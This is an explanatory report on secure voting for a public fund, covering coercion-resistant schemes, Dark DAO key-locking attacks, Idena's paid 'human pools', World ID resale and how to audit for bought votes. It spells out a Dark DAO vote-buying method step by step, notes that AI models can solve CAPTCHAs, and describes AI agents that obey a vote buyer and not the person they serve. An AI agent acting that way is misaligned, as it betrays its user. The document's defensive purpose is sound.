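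**SIV**, short for Secure Internet Voting, doesn't use a blockchain. Each voter receives a one-time code, and her device encrypts her choices together with a random verification number. The server removes the codes, and several organisations take turns shuffling and re-encrypting the ballots. They then decrypt the ballots together and publish each one beside its verification number, so voters can find their own. That number used to be a receipt, but SIV has since added an optional feature that lets a voter ask the election authority to cancel her ballot secretly and accept a new one. The authority proves that it made the change correctly without revealing whose ballot it changed. The voter still has to contact the authority without the coercer noticing. SIV would also suit Ana's directed budget badly because it publishes whole ballots, so the clinic's director could search them for an unusual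 split that he had prescribed.

**DAVINCI** divides the coordinator's work. Voters send encrypted ballots to servers called sequencers, which check them and add new random numbers to the encryption, so that voters can no longer prove what the ballots contain. A voter can replace her ballot as often as she likes. The system subtracts the old ballot from the encrypted total and adds the new one, and PSE says an observer can't tell a replaced ballot from one that was only re-encrypted. A separate group of *key wardens* decrypts only the final totals. But in the March 2026 version of the design by Vocdoni, the project behind DAVINCI, where each ballot is stored depends on the voter's position on the voter list and her account address. Anyone with the list and the stored data could therefore check whether Ana had voted, and so whether she had obeyed an order to abstain. A buyer could also run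 a sequencer, tell sellers to use it and keep the random numbers it adds, though sellers could still cheat him by replacing their ballots through another sequencer.

**Enclave** uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets computers calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In its voting system, CRISP, each voter has an entry on the blockchain that holds her encrypted vote, and she can replace that vote. Other people can add an encrypted zero to her entry, which changes the encrypted data but not the vote. Every change comes with a proof that it followed the rules, but the proof doesn't reveal whether someone voted, replaced a vote or added a zero. If Alice's entry changes after the director has paid her, he can't tell whether she cheated him. This works only if other people add zeros often enough. Otherwise, he can assume that every change is hers. A group of computers jointly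 decrypts the final totals, and their operators lose a deposit if they misbehave.

| | Who could reveal votes or replacements to a buyer | Who could obstruct the vote | Use by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACI | The coordinator | The coordinator, by withholding the result | Several funding rounds |
| SIV | The election authority, which knows who replaced a ballot | The administrator, by blocking ballots, though voters can detect this | About 30,000 votes in binding US elections |
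| DAVINCI | Enough key wardens acting together | Enough key wardens refusing to decrypt | Test network only |
| Enclave | Enough of the decrypting computers acting together | Enough of them going offline | Test networks only |

SIV's largest planned vote, to replace a Utah state senator, was expected to have about 70,000 eligible voters, far fewer than a fund for ten million adults would have. Enclave's developers aimed to launch their network in early 2026.

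DAVINCI and Enclave fit the directed budget best in principle, because they reveal only totals and don't depend on a single coordinator. DAVINCI is also cheaper than MACI, at about 5,800 gas per vote. But neither had handled a real vote by late 2025, so the fund should start with a small part of its money and ask outside researchers to attack the system. It should also require an in-person way to replace a stolen key, which none of these systems provides by itself. The case for using polling booths in the board election still holds.

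### Ballots that someone may decrypt later

PSE rates none of the twelve systems as safe against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if one is built, could break the encryption these systems use. Even years later, that could expose votes that people were promised would stay secret, though it wouldn't change a result or take back money already paid to projects.

MACI's records would be especially revealing, because anyone who broke the encryption could read all of Alice's messages, including the vote she showed the director and the one that replaced it. If the director did this, he would learn that she had cheated him and might still be able to punish her. Fresh keys would not hide her from an attacker who can work out private keys from public ones. He could take her registered key, recompute the number she submitted when she joined the poll, and find her voting key. DAVINCI's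 records might be easier to lose, because after about 18 days Ethereum deletes the kind of data DAVINCI uses, though anyone can copy it before then.

PSE considers quantum computers a medium- to long-term threat, but nobody knows when they might break the encryption that protects votes, and advances in mathematics could weaken it even without them. A fund that promises lifelong secrecy should therefore plan for its encryption to fail within its participants' lifetimes.

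The simplest protection is to keep encrypted ballots off permanent public records. MACI already has a relay service that posts only the hashes of messages on the blockchain, but it stores the messages themselves in a public file system. The fund could instead leave the messages with the coordinator and a few independent auditors, who would delete them once the period for challenging the result had passed. Ana could still check that the hash of her message was on the blockchain, and the journalist could still check the proof of the totals. The auditors would have to store their copies separately, because there would be no result if every copy were lost before the count.

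## Preventing the sale or rental of whole accounts

MACI, fake credentials and repeat voting all depend on participants controlling their own keys. If the clinic's director controls Ana's account, he needs no receipt, and encryption hides his purchase from everyone else. He could get that control with software that limits what her key can do, or by paying her to pass the identity checks while he runs the account. He could also offer her an AI agent that holds her credential.

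### How a Dark DAO locks a key

If Ana gives the director a copy of her key, he could use it for things she never agreed to, and she could use her own copy to change his choice. A Dark DAO prevents both by running on a *sealed processor*, a protected part of a computer chip that engineers call a trusted execution environment. Even the computer's owner can't read the secrets of a program running there or change what it does. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so the director can check remotely that Ana is running his program.

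Hacking Distributed described this kind of organisation in 2018, and *DAO Decentralization* presents a working prototype. If the fund let people create keys on their own devices, the attack would work like this:

1. Ana opens her account with the buyer's program, which creates her key inside a sealed processor and never shows it to her.
2. She registers the matching public key with the fund, which can't distinguish it from anyone else's.
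3. The director deposits $100 with the program, and Ana accepts his offer. The program pays her, and from then on only he can use her key to sign this year's allocation.
4. He has it sign a choice of the clinic. If Ana asks it to sign anything else for this year's budget, it refuses.
5. She can still use the key for everything else, including her board vote.

Ana can't escape by replacing her key in MACI or by voting again, because the program would have to sign those messages too. Identity checks don't help either, since she is a real person with a right to the account.

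The attack also costs little in transaction fees. At October 2023 prices, setting up a locked account and taking one bribe cost a seller about a third of a cent. For the 40,001 votes that would reverse the board election, fees would total about $131 and bribes $800,000.

A buyer who falls short of the votes he needs can lose everything he has spent, but a Dark DAO could sign up sellers secretly and act only once it had enough of them. A failed attempt might never come to light. Officials could pose as buyers to find sellers, but they would learn only about those who accepted their own bribes. Even a rumour of a Dark DAO could discredit a vote. Hacking Distributed suggests that a candidate who expects to lose could set one up in favour of his opponent for this purpose.

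Schemes that favour small contributions are also vulnerable to account rental. Under quadratic voting, someone who holds 256 tokens has √256, or 16, votes. If he keeps four tokens and lends four to each of 63 sellers, the 64 accounts have two votes each, or 128 in total. He has multiplied his voting power by eight, although every account belongs to a real person. The locked keys ensure that the sellers vote as he wishes and return his tokens.

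One practical obstacle in 2018 was that Intel, which made the best-known sealed processors, would have had to license the program. The prototype avoided this by using Oasis Sapphire, a public blockchain that already runs inside such processors. But Sapphire shows who sends each transaction, and researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in Intel's processors. A seller who keeps her key on her own computer can also switch the computer off. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues note in *Complete Knowledge* that the buyer then knows only that she can't vote against him. If a network of sealed processors held the key instead, she couldn't switch it off.

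In 2023, the prototype's developers did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders dominated most DAOs and a buyer could approach them directly. They were worried about systems with many equal participants, such as Ana's fund, which has ten million.

### Proving that nobody has locked the key

Many systems ask a user to prove that she knows her private key, usually by signing something. A sealed processor can sign for her, so the proof shows only that she can get that message signed. Kelkar and colleagues propose a stricter test, *complete knowledge*, which requires her to show that she could use the key for any purpose. To pass, she has to send the key through a channel that she can read. She may choose not to look at it, but the buyer can no longer be sure that she has no copy.

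One version uses a sealed processor for the opposite purpose, to prove that the account's owner can get the key. The processor runs an approved program that reveals the key to the owner on request, and it signs a statement that it is running that program. This assumes that nobody can run one sealed processor inside another. Someone who breaks into the processor could also forge the statement.

The second version uses the specialised chips sold for mining Bitcoin, which accept only unencrypted data. It relies on a property of many zero-knowledge proofs, which the earlier kiosk example illustrates. The kiosk used the secret number 3 to answer 8 − 2 × 3 = 2 when the envelope supplied 2. If the envelope had supplied 1, the answer would have been 8 − 1 × 3 = 5. Anyone who sees both answers can recover the secret by subtracting, since 5 − 2 = 3. The test makes the user's equipment work through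 a very large number of such answers within a time limit. She needs a mining chip to finish in time, and she can read what goes into it.

Few of the fund's ten million participants own a mining chip, so the sealed-processor version is more realistic. Kelkar and colleagues built it as a phone app, with a smart contract that checks the proof. People without a suitable phone would need another way to enrol.

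Complete knowledge can restore the protection that repeat voting and MACI give, because a seller who might have a copy of her key might also replace the buyer's choice. It restores less of the protection that fake credentials give, because a sealed processor could still reveal to the buyer which credential is real, although the buyer could no longer stop the seller from using it herself.

### Puzzles meant only for people

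Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Extractable ZK Proofs of Knowledge*, object that both kinds of hardware are difficult to use with blockchains. They propose a proof that needs no special chip but makes the user solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. A sealed processor that can't solve the puzzles has to show them to a person, and anyone who sees which puzzles it shows can work out the key. A voter who sells her vote would therefore expose her whole key, which should discourage her.

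This defence fails if a program can solve the puzzles. An AI model inside the sealed processor could then complete the proof without showing anything to anyone, and the key would stay locked. Current AI models can read distorted text and recognise objects in photographs, the tasks used in ordinary CAPTCHAs. Harder puzzles would help only if people could still solve them, and a public fund has to include people with poor eyesight and people who rarely use computers.

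The blockchain Idena used picture puzzles to check that its members were human. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman report in *Compressed to 0* that bots failed to create fake accounts there between August 2019 and May 2022. But by August 2022 Idena was adding noise to its pictures to make them harder for AI to recognise, and AI has improved a lot since then. The fund should therefore not rely on puzzles to prove that a key is unlocked.

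Even a perfect proof of complete knowledge shows only that somebody has full use of the key, not that this person is Ana, as Ohlhaver and colleagues also point out. If the director creates the key on his own phone and pays Ana to register it, he can pass the test himself. This is close to what happened at Idena.

### How Idena tried to prevent account sales

Idena aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same moment and solve six puzzles within two minutes. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures, chosen by other members, in two different orders, and the member had to pick the order that told a story. Because everyone took the test at once, one person could rarely keep more than one account, although a few very quick people may have managed two or three.

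Idena also tried to stop members from selling their keys. It locked 20 per cent of each account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the key could withdraw the stake at any time, but doing so closed the account. Suppose an account had earned $14 in each of 25 periods, so its stake was $70. If its owner sold the key for $50 and kept a copy, she could withdraw the $70 straight after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. A buyer also had to find someone to pass the test every few weeks, because an account that kept missing it lost its stake and its status.

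These measures worked against one-off sales. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that Idena had kept out bots and discouraged account trading, but that a different business had replaced them.

### Paying people to prove that they are human

Records on Idena's blockchain began to show groups of accounts sending their rewards to the same wallet at the same moment. Altered versions of Idena's software also began to let people take the test without seeing the keys to their accounts. The public notes on one version mentioned removing "dangerous buttons". In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that he ran a "human pool" of more than 500 people, whom he paid in local currency to take the test or find others who would.

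Ohlhaver and colleagues call this *puppeteering*. The locked stake did not prevent it, because the operator held the key from the start. He never had to buy the key from someone who might have kept a copy, and the stake in effect became his too.

The median reward was about $14 per period, and rewards sometimes fell below $2. The test took only about 15 minutes including preparation, so even a $1.60 reward amounted to $6.40 an hour. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated median earnings at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, two countries where operators admitted paying people. An operator could therefore pay the local wage and keep most of the reward.

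The operators replied that they provided a service. To earn full rewards, members had to keep a program called a node running on their computers, update its software, maintain a stable internet connection and exchange the tokens for money. A pool did all this for them and made penalties less likely. One Indonesian operator argued that pools helped Idena grow because they attracted people who wanted to take part without the complications.

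Idena first tried to inform the people in the pools by putting its web address on the puzzle pictures, so that they would see whose test they were taking. The pools kept growing, and few people seem to have taken back their accounts. One operator complained that someone had stolen his balance, but the blockchain records suggested that a pool member had found the keys and withdrawn the money.

In March 2021, Idena began letting accounts join a pool openly. One node could then serve the whole pool, so the operator no longer needed his members' keys. He could close their accounts, take their stakes and decide how to share most of the rewards. In return, the whole pool had only one vote.

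The change made pools visible but also more profitable. With *a* accounts, *c* and *m* for the two kinds of reward each account earned, *t* for the cost of taking the test and *n* for the cost of a node, an operator's profit rose from

a × (c + m − t − n)

to

a × (c + m − t) − n

If a node cost $1 per period, an operator with 500 accounts would save $499 per period by running one node instead of 500. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62 per cent to 27 per cent, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22 per cent to 61 per cent.

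### Who controlled the accounts

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operators held their members' keys:

- Many accounts joined or left a pool at the same moment or one straight after another.
- Accounts sent the operator rewards that they had earned before they joined, when he had not yet done anything for them.
- Operators kept the rewards and often sent them to an exchange instead of paying members through the blockchain.
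- When an account closed, its stake went to the operator.

The first two signs are more convincing than the other two. Idena's rules let pool operators receive rewards, close accounts and take stakes without holding members' keys, so the other two signs could appear in a pool whose members still held their own keys. But accounts had to join a pool themselves, and hundreds of independent people are unlikely to do so within moments of one another. All 31 pools had some accounts that acted together in this way, although payments were more mixed in two of them.

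Transfers of money between pools then showed that some had the same operator, so the 31 pools amounted to 23 separate operations. In May 2022, these controlled at least about 40 per cent of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48 per cent of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19 per cent of accounts and 24 per cent of rewards.

It is harder to show that the people in these pools did not understand what they had given up. Ohlhaver and colleagues could not see payments outside the blockchain or what operators had told their members. They argue that an honest service holding thousands of people's keys would have advertised and that some customers would have complained, but they found no adverts or complaints. Operators with about 14 per cent of all accounts also admitted paying people to take the test. A video from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part, but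 it was unclear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought it was a game.

The lack of complaints on Idena's forums is weak evidence, because satisfied customers have no reason to complain and others may not know the forums exist. Two of the three researchers, Nikulin and Berman, also had a financial interest in Idena, since both hold its tokens and Nikulin is a founder. Their finding is unflattering to Idena, though, and anyone can check the public records behind it.

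Control could have been more extensive, because the researchers did not examine 84 pools of between 15 and 100 accounts, and an operator could have run accounts that looked independent. Unless a voting scheme's rules prevent it, someone who holds the keys to 500 accounts can cast 500 votes, whether the members were deceived or content.

### Counting each pool as one voter

Idena's rules did prevent it. Because each pool had a single vote, the people outside the pools kept control of decisions even after they had become a minority. Ohlhaver and colleagues give these figures for 7 May 2022, from which the shares for small pools follow approximately:

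| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accounts | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools (under 15 accounts) | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Large pools (over 15 accounts) | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Idena had nearly 16,000 accounts at its peak that spring. About 4,260 independent accounts and just over 500 pools each had one vote, so the independent accounts held about 89 per cent of the votes. They used this majority to make rewards depend partly on how much money an account had locked up, which saved Idena from the puppeteers but ended its experiment with equal rewards.

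The rule worked because operators wanted money more than votes. They declared their pools to save the cost of running hundreds of nodes. An operator who wanted votes could have withdrawn his accounts from the pool, and each account would have regained its vote after three periods. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no operator do this.

Ana's fund could not count on the same behaviour. Someone who rents accounts to take over the board, or to send their budgets to his own project, gains nothing by declaring them. The rule would mostly punish honest groups, such as a family that asks one member to handle everyone's choices. It would also take most of the voting power away from people whom puppeteers had exploited, judging by Idena, where the 73 per cent of accounts that belonged to pools had only about 11 per cent of the votes.

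Frequent tests would not suit the fund either. If ten million adults each took a 15-minute test every two weeks, the tests would take 65 million hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $1.3 billion, or 13 per cent of the fund. The owner of a sham project could pay people the same wage to take the tests, spend $130 a year per account, and still direct $1,000 from each.

### Selling a World ID

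World, formerly Worldcoin, is a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Instead of using puzzles, it photographs a person's face and irises with a device called the Orb. If the person has not enrolled before, they receive a World ID, a digital credential that proves they are a unique person.

In May 2023, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World was not available, were buying verified identities from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) quotes the company's reply that there had been "a few hundred instances" among more than 1.7 million sign-ups. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*, the company said that people were selling World IDs, not the iris scans described in early reports. Sellers had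 their eyes scanned and the credential delivered to a buyer's app.

The company changed its sign-up process and replaced fixed QR codes with ones that keep changing. A buyer can send a picture of a fixed code to a seller in another country, but a changing code may expire before the seller reaches the Orb. The buyer could still send the current code over a live video call.

World also planned to let people reclaim a World ID by having their eyes scanned again, which would make buying one risky because the seller could take the buyer's $30 and then cancel the credential. As with Idena's locked stake, a buyer who fears cancellation can instead pay a little each month for as long as the account keeps working. Ohlhaver and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, the company had not yet introduced this form of recovery in December 2023. They also warned that a system where accounts are traded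 is not necessarily safe from puppeteering, since puppeteering followed at Idena once account sales had become difficult. The company acknowledged that its precautions "do not entirely safeguard against collusion".

The allegations returned in April 2026. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of crypto fraud, accused the project of giving rise to a black market in verified accounts. According to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*, he shared a screenshot of accounts on sale for as little as $0.50. AMBCrypto reports that he also said the real market was on the messaging service Telegram.

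A screenshot of an advert shows an asking price, but not how many accounts people bought or whether those accounts worked. The fall from $30 to $0.50 could mean that accounts had become easy to get, or that buyers expected to lose them quickly or could earn little with them. These prices are a poor guide to what an account in Ana's fund would cost, because that account would direct $1,000 a year.

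Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World has offered to place Orbs in its clients' offices, so that workers can enrol and prove on video calls that they are not deepfakes. But an employee may find it hard to refuse a scan at work, and an employer who supervises enrolment could see or keep the credential. Ana's fund should therefore not enrol people at their workplaces, even though doing so would be cheaper than running its own offices.

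### AI agents that hold a person's credential

AI agents could make renting an account look like ordinary use. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026, World launched tools for banks that combine checks for a live person, credentials and verification of AI agents. World has also outlined possible checks for agents that act on a person's behalf, according to *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (EconoTimes). World's strongest proof that someone is human still requires a visit to an Orb.

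Such checks can help a website tell whether a thousand agents represent a thousand people or one person with a thousand programs. But proof that a real person authorised an agent does not show whose instructions it follows. If the clinic's director offers Ana a free agent and $100 to use it, the fund sees a verified adult who has properly authorised her assistant, even if the assistant follows the director's instructions.

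A puppeteer would find it much easier to control accounts through agents than under Idena's system. An Idena operator with 500 accounts needed 500 people to solve puzzles in the same two minutes, every few weeks. With agents, each person might only have to give permission once. A live face check before every allocation would restore some of that work, but the puppeteer could pay people to look into their cameras, just as Idena's operators paid people to solve puzzles.

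Banning agents altogether would be hard to enforce, and it would take away real help. Someone who struggles with forms may want an agent to compare 20 projects and explain the differences. The fund can allow this without letting the agent control the account:

- The agent may prepare an allocation, but Ana has to confirm it with a credential that the agent never receives.
- She can change the allocation later without the agent, and the fund doesn't notify the agent when she does.
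- Any permission covers one year's budget and then expires.
- No agent may cast her board vote.

These rules protect someone who wants to keep control, but they don't stop a willing seller from typing her credential into the director's agent. The fund therefore also has to make that credential worth little to a buyer.

### Making the fund's accounts hard to rent

The fund can deal with locked keys without special chips by printing each person's credential on paper in a private booth, as TRIP does. Ana then has the whole credential before any sealed processor can receive it. The director can lock a copy but can't know whether she kept the paper. This depends on the rule against taking phones into the booth.

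Letting people replace a stolen credential in person would also discourage renting, as long as nothing public shows the replacement. A buyer who pays $300 in advance for five years of control could then lose the account the next day. To avoid this, he would have to pay each year, and only after the account's money had arrived. He would then have less time to profit from each deal and more sellers to keep satisfied.

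If the fund pays people cash, it should send the money to a bank account in the participant's name, even if someone else holds the credential. At Idena, operators received the rewards and decided how much to pass on. If the fund paid Ana directly, a puppeteer would have to ask her for the money every time, and she would at least learn that the account was worth something. Direct payment would not protect a person whose coercer also controls the bank account.

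Polling booths already protect the board election, because someone who rents 40,001 accounts gets no votes for the board unless the account holders go to a polling station and vote as he wishes. The main reason to rent accounts is therefore to control their directed budgets. An annual visit to an office to confirm the allocation in private would protect these budgets in the same way, but would remove much of the app's convenience. The fund could instead require the visit only from a random sample of participants each year. If it picked one in 20, the owner of a sham project who rented 1,000 accounts would have to send about 50 account holders to the office, where each could privately cancel the choice he had paid for.

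## Checking a running scheme for bought and forced choices

A satisfied seller has no reason to complain, and a victim of threats may be afraid to. The fund's auditors therefore can't rely on complaints to learn whether its safeguards work. They can question participants, try to buy choices themselves, watch for adverts and search the records for accounts whose activity is correlated.

### Asking about something people hide

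Few people admit to an interviewer that they took a gift for their vote. A *list experiment* lets them admit it without the interviewer knowing. After Nicaragua's municipal elections in 2008, interviewers listed things that campaigns do and asked people how many of them had happened, but not which. Gallego and Wantchekon (2012), in *Experiments on Clientelism and Vote-Buying*, describe the design. A random half of the sample heard four items:

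- putting up campaign posters in the neighbourhood or city
- visiting the person's home
- advertising on television or radio
- threatening the person to make them vote a certain way

The other half heard the same four and a fifth, "giving you a gift or doing you a favor".

The first group counted 2.06 items on average and the second 2.31. Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same experience of the first four items, so the difference comes from the fifth. If each group had 1,000 people, the first would report 2,060 items and the second 2,310, so about 250 people in the second group would have received a gift or favour. Gonzalez‐Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues (2012), in *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias*, put the rate at 24 per cent. When interviewers asked directly, only about 2 per cent said they had received one.

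Someone who answers "three" gives nothing away, though someone who answers "five" has admitted to everything on the list.

Asking about other people is simpler. In the same survey, 17.7 per cent said that vote buying had happened in their neighbourhood, which is not significantly different from the list estimate. But several people can report the same bribe. In an example from Gallego and Wantchekon, one person in a town of four receives an offer and the other three see it, so three of the four report vote buying among their neighbours.

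### How far to trust a list

List experiments need very large samples, because only half the people hear the sensitive item and the other items add noise to every answer. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Using two different lists, so that everyone hears the sensitive item once, roughly halves the number needed. The Nicaraguan survey had only 1,008 people. With Blair and colleagues' typical values, its margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 13 to 35 per cent. The sample was also too small to show whether parties had targeted the poor.

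*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives corrected figures for 19 studies of vote buying, in which direct questions produced rates 8.4 percentage points lower than list experiments on average. In a survey of 1,000 people, a list experiment is the better choice only if people's reluctance to admit vote buying lowers the direct rate by more than 5.6 points. List experiments are therefore worthwhile where vote buying is common, but less suited to the election of the fund's board, which a buyer could reverse with 40,001 votes, or 1 per cent of those cast. If 1 per cent of voters sold their votes, a direct question could understate the rate by at most 1 point, while a list experiment would need more than 120,000 people to distinguish 1 per cent from zero.

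Careless answers also matter more when the true rate is low. If 3 per cent of people always pick the highest number, they answer "four" in one group and "five" in the other, which adds about 3 percentage points to the estimated rate of vote buying even if no votes were bought. Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, describes an American survey whose list included abduction by aliens. Of the people who saw that item, 2.4 per cent claimed everything on the list, which also included a tax audit and jury service. The simple difference in averages was still close to zero, but a more complex statistical model, which treats such answers as truthful, gave a far higher estimate.

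Some people report more items simply because the list is longer. Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, tested this in Singapore by adding a fifth item that was false for everyone, an invitation to dinner with the prime minister the following week. The average number of items reported rose from 1.72 to 1.85, which would imply that 13 per cent of people had been invited. The added item made no difference among people with a college education, but it raised the average from 1.49 to 2.08 among the few with at most primary schooling. Ostwald and Riambau recommend adding an obviously false item to the shorter list so that both lists are the same length.

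List experiments can also underestimate vote buying. In a survey of 4,800 Mexicans after the 2015 elections, the list experiment gave an estimate of 6 per cent for the share who had received gifts, while 51 per cent said yes when asked directly about each party. The direct figure was still 25 per cent after excluding campaign merchandise such as T-shirts and pencils. Castro Cornejo and Beltrán (2020), in *List Experiments, Political Sophistication, and Vote Buying*, argue that less educated people find the lists hard to follow, and that parties target these people. Interviewers may also contribute to the error. Kao and Lust, in *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, found in three countries that people revealed their answers to individual items more than half the time, although the method is meant to keep those answers hidden.

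The fund should therefore ask both kinds of question every year and pay more attention to changes in the answers than to their level. It should also ask separately about each kind of buyer, since Ana may not think of her brother-in-law when an interviewer mentions "offers".

### Trying to buy a choice

In a controlled purchase test, authorised testers pose as buyers and record how many people agree to sell and at what price. The law has to exempt them from bans on vote buying. In the board election, they should stop once they have agreed on a price, because a completed purchase would corrupt the vote. With a directed budget, they can also have the seller choose a decoy project, after which the fund gives her the $1,000 to allocate again.

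If the testers approach people at random, refusals are evidence that few would sell. Suppose a buyer needs 2 per cent of the leading slate's supporters, and exactly that share would sell for $20. The chance that 150 randomly chosen supporters would all refuse $20 is then 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. But people who refuse a stranger may accept the same offer from a neighbour, so the test is weak evidence of how local buyers would fare.

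Testers can also pose as sellers, which may be more useful because buyers then explain what proof they want. If a buyer pays in full for a code that the app displays, that code is a receipt the designers missed. If buyers lose interest in screenshots and start asking for whole accounts, the fund has probably stopped screenshots from working as proof and now needs to address the sale of accounts.

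These tests can trap people who would never have met a real buyer. Someone behind on her rent may accept $500 from a tester, although no real buyer would have offered so much. A daughter who manages her father's account may answer an advert without understanding what it asks for. The fund should use purchase tests to measure prices and find receipts, not to prosecute the people who accept. It should also announce the programme in advance, to avoid the criticism that blockful's stress test drew at Arbitrum.

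### Adverts and suspicious patterns

Monitoring resale adverts takes little effort, but a seller may be a fraudster with no accounts, or may advertise the same ten accounts on five sites. Test purchases can show whether an account works, but not whether its registered owner sold it or is a victim who doesn't know that someone else has her credential. Monitoring adverts also can't detect coercion within families or deals between people who know each other.

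The fund could use statistical searches to find accounts that act alike, as many accounts in Idena's pools did. For example, it could look for many accounts that use one phone, allocate within seconds of one another or send their cash payments to the same bank account. It could also look for places where people who had never taken part all suddenly start to.

Even an accurate program flags many innocent people when few accounts are rented. Suppose 1 per cent of the ten million accounts are rented, and a program flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 90,000 rented accounts and 198,000 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the accounts it flags belong to people who have done nothing wrong. These people may be a family sharing one phone, or residents of a care home who all get help on the same afternoon. A trade union that recommends a project to its members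 produces the same pattern as a buyer.

These patterns become less reliable over time, because puppeteers learn to use different phones and spread out their allocations, while families have no reason to change their behavior. The fund should never freeze an account because of a pattern alone. It can invite the holder to confirm the allocation privately at an office, as it does with participants picked at random each year, so that an invitation isn't an accusation.

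### Secrecy hides bought votes from auditors too

If the auditors had a public test for bought votes, the clinic's director could run it on Ana's vote and see whether she had kept her promise. A test that only the auditors could run would give the director a reason to bribe them. A system that hides choices from buyers therefore also has to hide most of the evidence an auditor would want.

How much remains depends on who can read the choices:

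| | Public choices | A coordinator can read them | Only the totals are readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer check a seller? | Yes | Yes, if the coordinator helps him | Not unless she has another receipt |
| Can auditors find accounts that choose alike? | Yes | Only through the coordinator | No |
| Can auditors count replaced choices? | Yes, if the record keeps old versions | Yes, through the coordinator | Usually not |
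| Can officials remove bought votes from the result? | Yes, if they can identify them | Only by relying on the coordinator | No, they can only hold a new vote |

In a system like MACI, the coordinator could publish how many people replaced a choice, but that number measures pressure as poorly as it does in Estonia. Every inspection of individual choices also creates another opportunity for a leak.

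Auditors can look for forced choices by comparing group totals, without seeing any individual's choice. Suppose the fund invites one participant in 20 to an office where they can change their choices alone, and adds up these people's encrypted choices before and after the visit. A project with 40,000 supporters would have about 2,000 of them in the sample. If 30 per cent of those leave the project, compared with 3 per cent at similar projects, someone has probably been forcing people to choose it. The auditors would still miss people who willingly sold their choices, because those people have no reason to change them.

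Even when people sell their choices willingly, auditors can look for the buyer's payments. If the clinic pays 1,000 people $100 each, the $100,000 has to come from its accounts or its director's own money. Auditors can look for unexplained cash withdrawals, gift card purchases and payments to invented consultants without knowing who chose the clinic. The fund can also hold back part of each project's money until the auditors have finished. Auditors must be careful not to treat every benefit as a bribe. A clinic that offers free blood tests to the whole village is not buying choices, though it would be if it offered them only to people who promised to choose it.

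This makes secrecy less of an obstacle for directed budgets, where the main suspects are the recipients on the approved list. But someone who buys votes for the board may have no visible connection to the fund.

### Punishing buyers and protecting witnesses

Laws against vote buying usually punish the deal itself, so prosecutors don't need to know how anyone voted. American federal law, for example, covers even an offer of money, as well as paying someone not to vote. A directed budget is not an election, so the country would need to extend its ban to kickbacks for allocations.

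The seller is usually the best witness to a bought choice. If the law punishes sellers as well as buyers, she has to confess to a crime to report the deal, and the buyer can use the threat of prosecution to keep her quiet.

Moldova has recently enforced its ban on a large scale. Before the presidential election and referendum of October 2024, police reported a scheme that had allegedly paid about 130,000 voters, almost a tenth of the normal turnout. The police chief said that a group led by Ilan Șor, a fugitive convicted in a bank fraud case, had organised it. Radio Moldova reported before the next election that investigators had summoned 6,903 people, more than 3,760 had cooperated, and the state had collected over 14 million lei in fines (roughly €700,000, or about €5 for each voter in the alleged scheme). It also reported that people who cooperate and provide relevant information are exempt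 from fines.

Fining voters is easier than arresting an organiser who has fled. *Poverty Buys Votes in Moldova* (Vîrlan, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 25,800 administrative offence reports and 77 criminal cases from September 2024 to August 2025. Women, older people and people without stable work were the most frequent targets in cases about accepting bribes. *Balancing Enforcement and Anticorruption Messaging* (Rebegea and Fox, 2025) recommends combining firm enforcement with messages that respect voters instead of frightening or blaming them. Its evidence comes from a programme in Moldova run by the National Democratic Institute, where Fox works.

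Immunity for sellers who report can greatly increase a buyer's risk. Suppose the clinic's director buys 100 budgets and gains $900 on each, for a total of $90,000. At the earlier reporting rate of 1 in 10,000 sellers, the chance that at least one of them reports him is about 1 per cent. If immunity raises the rate to 1 in 100, that chance rises to 63 per cent. If being reported always leads to a $500,000 penalty, his expected loss rises from about $5,000 to about $317,000, which is more than he gains.

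Giving all sellers immunity would make votes cheaper to buy, because the legal risk of selling raises the price. The exemption should therefore apply only to sellers who come forward with useful information, and not to anyone who recruited others. Victims of threats should face no punishment, whether or not they report.

Paying informants can make people less willing to report. FREE Policy Briefs' *Can Financial Rewards Encourage Reporting of Electoral Fraud* describes a survey of 1,550 Moldovan adults shortly before the election of September 2025. Without a reward, 38 per cent said they were very likely to report someone from their community who had sold a vote. An offer of 400 lei, about €20, lowered this to 30 per cent. It also lowered willingness to report a political group that paid people to attend a rally, from 43 to 34 per cent. A moral message didn't help either. Respondents were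 answering about imaginary situations, and a larger reward might have had a different effect.

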